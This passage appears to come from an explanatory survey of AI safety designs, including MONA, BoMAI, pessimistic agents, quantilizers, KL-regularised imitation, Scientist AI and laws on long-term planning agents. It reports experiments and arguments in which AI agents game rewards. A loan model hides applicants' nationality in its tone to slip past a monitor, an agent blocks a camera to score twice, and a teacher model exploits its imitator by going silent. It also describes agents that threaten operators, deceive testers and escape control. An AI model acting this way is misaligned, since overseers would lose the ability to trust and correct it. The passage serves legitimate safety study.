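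A schedule that explored with probability $1/i$ in episode $i$ would meet this condition and call on the mentor about 14 times in the first million episodes. A constant 1% would not meet it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better than any person, but present this as speculation.

It is harder to tell whether BoMAI will stay indifferent to the outside world, because it has to learn that events outside can't affect its reward. It might instead model its reward as whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, which the operator could change after leaving the room. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, past rewards fit both explanations equally well, as with the magic box and the camera.

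Cohen and colleagues address this by changing the prior. They multiply the weight of each explanation by a factor $\beta$, which is below 1, for every unit of memory it needs to predict what happens during an episode. An explanation that covers only the room can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. They assume that any sufficiently accurate explanation in which the outside world affects reward needs more memory. If $\beta$ is one half, 20 extra units of memory reduce an explanation's prior weight by a factor of about a million.

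Given this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless explanations approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The evidence for the assumption is thin. It comes from a comparison of programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, where those for larger environments used more memory.

In the conference version of the paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) call BoMAI "wildly intractable" and make only informal claims about its behaviour before it reaches this limit. They expect it to learn early, perhaps while the mentor is in charge, that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and to learn this well before it has a detailed enough model of the outside world to make plans about it.

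They also accept that BoMAI would try to give convincing answers, which may not be correct. They suggest asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. BoMAI might even threaten the operator with some harm outside the room unless he gives it reward. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves.

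### Training on one step at a time

No real computer could run BoMAI. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a related idea to networks that developers can actually train. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ with its own reward and with the rewards that follow, so it favours actions with a high value of

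$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

MONA drops the sum over later steps. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and training favours actions with a high value of

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to give this approval without seeing what the action actually leads to.

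Farquhar and colleagues count a new step whenever the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to. A test therefore takes at least two steps, one to act and another to use the result. One-step optimisation can't reinforce the first step based on what happens in the second. If a MONA agent runs tests, either its overseer approved of them or the model already tended to run them before this training began.

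MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return in a way its designers wouldn't want, by taking steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues built three environments where this can happen. In each of the two that use language models, they gave both training methods the same feedback.

In the first of these, a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It earns reward for correct tests, whether or not they cover the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a better, hidden set of tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. The model was already good at such problems before training, so the researchers prompted it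 to start as a "bad programmer". They believe this affected the training in subtle ways.

In the other language-model environment, a model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the made-up data, nationality always predicts the right decision, and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality, though a monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers swapped the nationalities.

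In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the first model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so the penalty may not have taught it to hide what it was doing.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The agent did the task as intended when it had accurate approval and a horizon of one step, but it learned to block the camera with longer horizons.

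### A reproduction with a learned overseer

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the last of these tasks again and examines what happens when the approval comes from a trained model instead of an exact calculation.

| Result | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
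| Does the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from data that the original team released, so they confirm the team's analysis but don't independently replicate the training. The last column comes from Heath's small pilot. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly failed at the task of pushing a box into a hole, so the pilot is a weak test of whether learned approval prevents cheating.

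The learned approval also depends on knowing what cheating looks like. Heath trained one model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, then used the difference between their predictions as the reward. MONA is supposed to work even when the overseer can't recognise the cheating, but this version doesn't test that.

### Approval can bring long plans back

One objection to calling MONA short-sighted is that the overseer can see far ahead. In the ten-round game, a one-step agent gives up 0.1 by testing the unknown option. If the overseer adds more than 0.1 in approval for the test, the agent will run it. Its behavior would then look like that of an agent that understands the value of information.

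Farquhar and colleagues want agents that can carry out long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step makes sense. Such an agent runs the experiments that its overseer considers worthwhile. The overseer doesn't approve experiments whose value it can't see, whether they are brilliant or dangerous.

That restriction is also the main reason performance suffers. When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent would probably never have found the move, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They still think a MONA agent could be better than any person at some tasks, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. They advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of early 2025 and save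 MONA for more capable ones.

Basing the approval on how things turn out can bring the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by letting a frozen copy of a model make the decision from the rewritten application, and using the result as approval for the rewriting. The agent cheated again, learning to slant its text so that the frozen model would decide by nationality even though the text didn't state it. The more the approval depends on real outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. If the overseer waits for the final reward and derives the approval from it, the two are the same.

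Even with proper approval, the agent has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but not those of later steps. It might therefore make a bad action sound good to get a high rating. They acknowledge that MONA doesn't solve this problem, but argue that people can usually catch a single bad step more easily than a bad plan spread over many steps.

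### When a short horizon doesn't hold

An agent trained on a short-horizon objective may still behave in far-sighted ways. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one word at a time yet write coherent paragraphs. MONA removes the training incentive for long plans, but a model that already makes such plans may keep making them.

Training can also select for effects beyond the horizon the designers set. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a game that an agent plays against its past self. In each round the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one.

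| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1. An agent that counts only the current reward should defect every time and get −0.5 per round, while an agent that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so that later rewards shouldn't matter, and a simple learning method did learn to defect.

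They then trained many such agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Developers use this method, called population-based training, to find good settings for a learning algorithm. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but selection acted over a longer period, in which agents that happened to cooperate did better and were copied more often.

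Cooperation appeared even when the replacement happened after every round. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a higher reward when agents are compared. A similar correlation affected Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. With a discount factor of zero and no outer selection, the agent ended up cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its cooperative rounds had mostly followed other cooperative rounds, which made cooperation look better than it was.

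Krueger and colleagues propose moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the normal level in most versions of the game, but it worked poorly in a more realistic simulation, where a program recommends news articles and predicts what readers will click on. With population-based training, the program's accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and moving the programs between copies didn't prevent this.

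These are toy experiments, and the policy trained with the simple learning method had a single adjustable number. They prove that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but not that large models will behave like this. Still, the mechanism is worth taking seriously because it could arise in ordinary development. A developer who trains several models with MONA and keeps the one that does best on month-long projects is also selecting for long-run success, whatever objective each training run uses.

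### Keeping the horizon short

Short horizons already occur in ordinary machine learning. On Hear This Idea, Cohen said one could describe supervised learning, where a program learns to give the right label for each example, as very myopic reinforcement learning. Developers have also trained chatbots on ratings of single replies. In both cases the task ended after one step, so developers didn't have to choose a short horizon for safety.

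This changes when developers want a model to finish tasks that take many steps, where the payoff may come only at the end. LaMer, whose training counted later attempts, clearly outperformed the ordinary agent within three attempts. Given gains like that and the commercial pressure for agents that can work alone, developers would have to justify a one-step horizon. Cohen's view that rational planning is the default looks fairly strong here, since agents would stay short-sighted only if developers kept choosing to make them that way.

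Approval from an overseer can recover some of the lost performance, but carefully approving every step takes work, and the easy way to automate approval is to base it on outcomes. Developers can also choose an intermediate horizon. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that optimises reward over the next few steps and relies on approval after that. In Camera Dropbox, agents with noisy approval needed this longer horizon to do the task well, and over a range of horizons they did it without cheating.

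To find that range, a developer needs some way to tell good behaviour from cheating, and the reward doesn't provide one. A developer who lengthened the horizon gradually and watched only the measured reward would see it rise again when the agent started blocking the camera.

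## Agents designed to be cautious or to stay close to human behaviour

A short horizon also rules out useful long plans. Other designs keep the long horizon and change how the agent chooses among plans. Some agents assume the worst about anything unfamiliar. Others stay close to a base policy, a reference behaviour that developers usually copy from people.

The ten-round game shows how differently these agents treat experiments. Testing the unknown option once and then keeping the better option has an expected return of 6.7, compared with 5 for staying safe. Suppose the base policy comes from people who test in 5% of games and stay safe in the rest.

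### Planning for the worst credible case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes the agent that Cohen offered as an exception to his own prediction. This pessimistic agent values a plan by its return in the worst environment it still finds credible, instead of by its average return across environments.

To decide what is credible, the agent ranks its explanations of the world by probability and takes them in order until they cover more than a fixed share $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%. If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is that set and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under explanation $\nu$, the agent follows

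$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

In the ten-round game, the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the unknown option being worthless and 0.4 to it being good, so it has to consider both explanations to cover 95% of the probability. In the worst case, where the option is worthless, testing it brings 4.5 in total. Staying safe always brings 5, so the agent stays safe. A longer game doesn't change this, because over a thousand rounds the worst case is 499.5 with the test and 500 without it.

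The agent learns nothing about the unknown option by staying safe, so its beliefs never change and it never tests the option on its own. It would try the option only if it were already more than 95% sure that the option was good, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent would need only a one-in-eleven chance.

Cohen and Hutter keep the agent from staying stuck by giving it a mentor, who may be a person, to choose some actions for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws one explanation of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose if this amount exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if every plan might earn no reward.

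Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would test the option and keep the better one. With probability 0.4, the agent draws the world where the option is good and the mentor averages 1 per round, which is 0.5 more than the agent can count on. It hands over if this gap exceeds the margin. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, that happens a quarter of the time, so the agent asks for help in the first round with probability 0.1. If the mentor's test brings a reward, the agent stops considering the explanation in which the option is bad and keeps choosing the option without help.

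### What pessimism guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of asking for help approaches zero. As with BoMAI, the proof assumes that the agent's prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which brings a reward of 1, and tails, which brings 0.5. The agent ends up picking heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

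The main safety result is about events that have never happened, such as the agent cutting off a city's power. One of the agent's explanations matches the true environment until that event and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Nothing the agent has observed counts against this explanation, so its probability never falls relative to that of the true environment. While it remains in the credible set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case return of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

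A threat like this kept the agent with a dogmatic prior following a bad policy. Cohen and Hutter use the same mechanism as a safeguard. It works even if the designers never thought of the event, because the agent only needs explanations complex enough to recognise it.

If $w_E$ is the prior probability of the explanation that predicts disaster after event $E$, the agent avoids being the first to cause $E$ with probability at least

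$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

This can require extreme pessimism. If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires the credible set to cover all but a hundred-millionth of the agent's belief. If the set covers only 95%, the formula gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control can make the agent more confident in the truth, which also raises the weight of this explanation.

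The theorem applies to any unprecedented event, harmful or helpful, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing an unfamiliar disaster may also avoid an unfamiliar cure. Cohen and Hutter still expect the agent to outperform many people, arguing informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. They have no practical algorithm for a powerful version of the agent, and their performance results don't bound how long it will take to match its mentor.

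Cohen and Hutter also consider an agent that could take over the source of its reward, as in the magic box example. A Bayesian agent might run the test with the sheet of paper, but a pessimistic one would compare the worst cases. If the box explanation is right, using the sheet gains nothing and wastes a round, so the pessimistic agent leaves the camera alone for as long as it finds that explanation credible. Cohen and Hutter warn that this argument is also informal and needs more rigorous support.

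### How much help a careful learner needs

An agent that asks for help leaves the risky experiments to someone else, who may not always be available. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how little help an agent needs. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has an almost perfect average payoff, but only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand rounds.

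"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learner could learn from a stream of examples if mistakes were harmless. For that case, the paper gives a method under which the agent's shortfall in performance and its rate of asking both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

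Cohen and Hutter make a similar assumption when they include the mentor's true policy in the agent's prior. In both cases, the agent can become independent because the mentor's behaviour has a pattern the agent can learn. Neither result applies if the mentor uses knowledge that the agent cannot represent.

### Copying people

The simplest way to stay close to human behaviour is to imitate it. A perfect imitator of the base policy tests in 5% of ten-round games and averages about 5.09. It takes each action as often as people do, so its results are no better than theirs.

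In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that predicting human text very accurately might take more intelligence than any person has. An imitator would then have ability it didn't use, because its choices would only be as good as a person's. He thought developers might be able to make use of that ability by retraining the system for a different goal, but he wasn't sure how easy this would be.

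An agent that imitates people can still plan rationally if the people it copies do. Suppose they always test the unknown option in long games and never in one-round games. A good imitator has to do the same, even in games of unfamiliar length, so it must somehow take the number of rounds into account. Imitation does limit how far the agent's planning can go beyond that of people. Cohen considers this much safer than reinforcement learning, and describes chatbots as a hybrid of the two whose strength comes mostly from imitation.

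### Choosing among the better human plans

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which allows a limited improvement on imitation. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from her institute, MIRI, explains the motivation with an agent told to make money on the stock market. An agent that simply maximises might crash the market, because its goal doesn't count a crash as a loss.

A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible behaviours by expected return and picks at random from the best fraction, such as the best 10%. In the ten-round game, people test 5% of the time. These cases make up half of the best 10%, and cases of staying safe make up the rest, so the agent tests 50% of the time and averages 5.85.

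A quantilizer that uses the best 10% can make no behaviour more than ten times as likely as it was under the base policy. If people do something disastrous once in a million games, the quantilizer will do it at most once in 100,000 games on average, however well it scores. A quantilizer that uses the best 1% allows a hundredfold increase. The designer can thus limit the risk without knowing what the disaster would be.

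The same limit applies to good actions. If people tested in only one game out of a thousand, this quantilizer would test in one out of a hundred. The guarantee also depends on whether the agent ranks whole plans or single actions. If it picks from the best 10% separately at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence could become ten billion times as likely as it is in human behaviour, and the limit would give very little protection.

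A quantilizer is only as safe as its base policy, and it favours the plans that score best. If one in a thousand of the base policy's plans gets a high score by exploiting a mistake in the reward, such plans could make up one in a hundred of the quantilizer's choices.

### Paying to depart from the base policy

Developers of language models have often used a softer limit. The agent maximises its return minus a penalty that grows as its policy $\pi$ departs from the base policy $\pi_0$:

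$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, and $\lambda$ is its weight. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective, which multiplies each behaviour's base probability by $e^{R/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. With a weight of 1, the agent tests with probability

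$$\frac{0.05\,e^{1.7}}{0.05\,e^{1.7}+0.95} \approx 22\%,$$

where 1.7 is the difference between 6.7 and 5. Testing every time would cost about 3.0 in penalties and gain only about 1.6 over the base policy, so the agent compromises.

| Design | Chance of testing | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 100% | 6.70 |
| Pessimistic, before any help | 0% | 5.00 |
| Imitation | 5% | 5.09 |
| Quantilizer, best 10% | 50% | 5.85 |
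| Divergence penalty, weight 1 | 22% | 5.38 |

The quantilizer's limit stays the same however large the rewards are, but a penalty can lose its effect as they grow. With the same penalty weight, the agent would test 68% of the time in a twenty-round game and almost always in a hundred-round game. The penalty always rules out actions that the base policy never takes, because the penalty for them is infinite.

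### Why a learned imitation is a weaker safeguard

That guarantee is less valuable in practice because the base policy is a model trained to predict people, rather than the people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that an agent can stay close to such a model while behaving in ways those people never would.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a 1% chance because the evidence doesn't rule it out. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from actual human behaviour. The problem is worst in new situations, where a sensible model's predictions of what people would do have to be uncertain.

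The proof of this uses a kind of explanation that the pessimistic agent also considers. One explanation of the human data is that people behave normally until an unprecedented event occurs, and then do whatever maximises reward. This predicts every past action as well as the explanation that people always behave normally, so past data can't count against it. The pessimistic agent holds back because it can't rule out this possibility, but an agent that stays close to an imitator is allowed to act on it.

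In the theoretical setting, each extra bit needed to describe an explanation halves its prior probability. If "maximise reward after the event" takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary explanation. An agent that waits for the event and then starts maximising reward incurs a one-off penalty of at most about 14. After that it incurs almost no penalty, because the new behaviour makes the unusual explanation more probable and the imitator then predicts more of the same behaviour. With a penalty weight of 1, the switch is worthwhile if it raises lifetime return by more than 14.

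More training data hardly helps. It makes simple first-time events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur for the first time increases extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model, Mixtral. It played a teacher talking to a student, and another copy of Mixtral played the student. The teacher earned more reward when an automatic rater judged the student's replies to be more positive. The researchers capped the total divergence from Mixtral's normal behaviour in each conversation, because a fixed penalty for divergence had stopped restraining the agent once it found a strategy with enough reward.

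With the looser limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the rater scored an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum. Short exchanges left room for more of these rewards. The agent used most of its allowance in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With the tighter limit, the agent tried to do the same and partly succeeded.

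Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared transcripts in pairs.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and tighter limit | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and looser limit | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Tighter limit and looser limit | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The tighter limit would allow a complete switch only to behaviour that Mixtral produces at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. Mixtral, the imitator, seems to have overestimated how often people do something so simple, and the agent exploited this error.

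The experiment supports part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the theorem assumes that reward maximisation in general is simple, which the experiment doesn't test. The agent also exploited an obvious flaw in the reward from the start, rather than after a new event. Cohen and colleagues trained only a handful of agents, and they say present systems are too weak to show the full failure.

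### An imitator that admits doubt

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy. It keeps every credible model of the human demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if three credible models assign probabilities of 5%, 2% and 0% to testing, and the rest to staying safe, the cautious imitator never tests, stays safe 95% of the time, and asks for help the other 5%.

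If the true human policy is among the credible models, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the human would. An agent that stays within a given divergence from the imitator therefore stays within the same divergence from the human. Cohen and colleagues contrast the principle of avoiding what "I wouldn't do" with that of avoiding what "I mightn't do".

The agent may need help for a long time. The proof shows that the cubes of its probabilities of asking for help at each step have a finite sum, which would allow it to ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. It may also have to give up brilliant plans because no person would have tried them. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator well. Training several models and taking the lowest probability might help, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could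 be catastrophic, because all the models might leave out the same possibility.

### Forming hypotheses without acting on them

All these agents still choose actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI whose most capable part would not choose actions. That part forms hypotheses and estimates how likely they are, and its designers intend it to have no goals of its own.

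If such a system were asked about the ten-round game, it would answer that the unknown option has a 0.4 chance of being good and that testing it has an expected return of 6.7. It wouldn't run the test itself, so a person or a separate program would have to decide that 6.7 is better than 5 and act on it. The system would do the reasoning behind a good experiment without testing hypotheses in the behavioural sense.

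*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how unwanted goals arise, and traces them to two sources. A model trained to imitate human text may pick up human drives, and training that rewards a model for the effects of its answers favours answers that steer people.

*AI Safety* (2026) proposes to deal with the first source by labelling most text as something that somebody said. If a company announces that its product is safe, for example, the training data would record that the company made the statement on a certain date. The Predictor, the core of the system, would have to estimate separately whether the product is safe. It would then treat a text full of ambition or deceit as evidence about the writer, rather than as a text to continue in the same spirit.

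To deal with the second, the designers must train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never on the effects of its own answers. If someone later observes those effects, the designers may add them to the data for a new training run, but only as more facts to explain. They also must not choose among saved versions of the Predictor by how well each did in use, because that kind of outer selection made some short-sighted agents cooperate with their future selves.

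A separate program, the scaffold, passes questions to the Predictor and controls how the answers are used. Before releasing an answer or taking an action, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely that answer or action is to cause specified harms. If the predicted risk is too far above the risk of doing nothing, the scaffold withholds the answer or blocks the action.

### The proof and its assumptions

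Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would need many coordinated errors, such as underestimating a danger again and again so that the safety check never blocks the plan. They prove that

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

To define $R$, they group untrained, randomly initialised Predictors by score on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

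Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but don't measure them. If a harm needed thirty independent errors, each with a 10% chance, all thirty would almost never occur together. But a single mechanism inside a network could cause all thirty at once, and the calculation would then greatly underestimate the risk. They answer that training never rewards the harm, so it doesn't directly favour such a mechanism. That is plausible, though a network might still develop one as a side effect of learning something else.

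A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* doubted that a powerful hypothesis generator could lack goals, because it would probably form hypotheses about itself, and errors in its model of the world could work like persistent goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor can model itself and forecast the effects of its own answers. They reply that training doesn't reward it for steering those effects, and that it keeps no memory from one question to the next. This reply addresses the concern about self-knowledge better than the concern about errors. They also acknowledge that some beliefs inside the network might never appear in its explanations.

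### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with a good enough predictor can build a planner in a few lines of code. The program lists possible plans, uses the predictor to estimate the expected return of each, and carries out the best. It could pursue a harmful goal in the same way. In the ten-round game, the estimates would be 6.7 and 5, so the program would run the test, as a Bayes-optimal agent would.

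Bengio and colleagues accept this, but reply that the goals of such an agent would be written in code that people can inspect, and that the Predictor could check every proposed action for harm. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, goals can develop inside the network where nobody sees them. The separation therefore protects against goals that nobody chose, but a person could still choose bad goals or remove the safety check. Their proof does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

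Their 2026 paper makes the proposal more precise but does not supply a working system. It states what the labelling of text must achieve but gives no finished method. Its guarantees about accuracy hold only in the limit as data and computation increase. They also guarantee only honesty about the available evidence, which may be insufficient to reveal a danger.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports experiments with language models that check actions by predicting their consequences. Relying more heavily on these predictions did not steadily improve safety, and could make agents complete fewer tasks.

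### Restricting long-term planners by law

Each of these designs has a drawback that developers would have to accept, and commercial pressure to build independent agents gives them a reason not to. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) therefore proposes laws that would require reporting and control the production of "long-term planning agents". These agents are designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans they expect to serve a goal better over a long horizon.

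CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, quotes the central rule, that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). Regulators would also strictly control the resources needed to build them. They would have to judge capability by indirect signs, since the law is meant to apply before anyone builds a dangerous system.

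The first reason for the rule is that a far-sighted agent gains by taking control of its reward away from people, as in the magic box example. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planners in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, including planners that don't learn from reward.

The second reason is that tests may not reveal the danger. In the interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen explained that a tester can't give a very capable agent a real chance to escape, because it might succeed. The tester could offer a fake chance, but an agent that recognises it as fake has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Years of successful tests on weaker agents would provide no evidence about the first agent that can recognise a test.

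Cohen thinks some possible long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent", but says nobody knows how to build them or check that they are safe. A later proposal, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), describes him as holding that developers should never build agents with certain capabilities. In the interview, however, he said that governments should relax the rules once science offers a way to be confident in such agents.

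The definition depends on what a system is designed to do, which could make it hard to apply. The Sokoban networks, for example, learned to plan without being programmed to. Cohen's main example of a long-term planning agent is a reinforcement learner with a long horizon, so he evidently means to include systems trained for long-term success, whether or not developers write the planning procedure. Applying the law would then mean examining the training objective as well as the code. A pessimistic agent with a long horizon might also fall under the definition, even though Cohen designed it to be safe. He accepts that the rule would stop some harmless systems, because nobody can yet tell in advance which systems are harmless.
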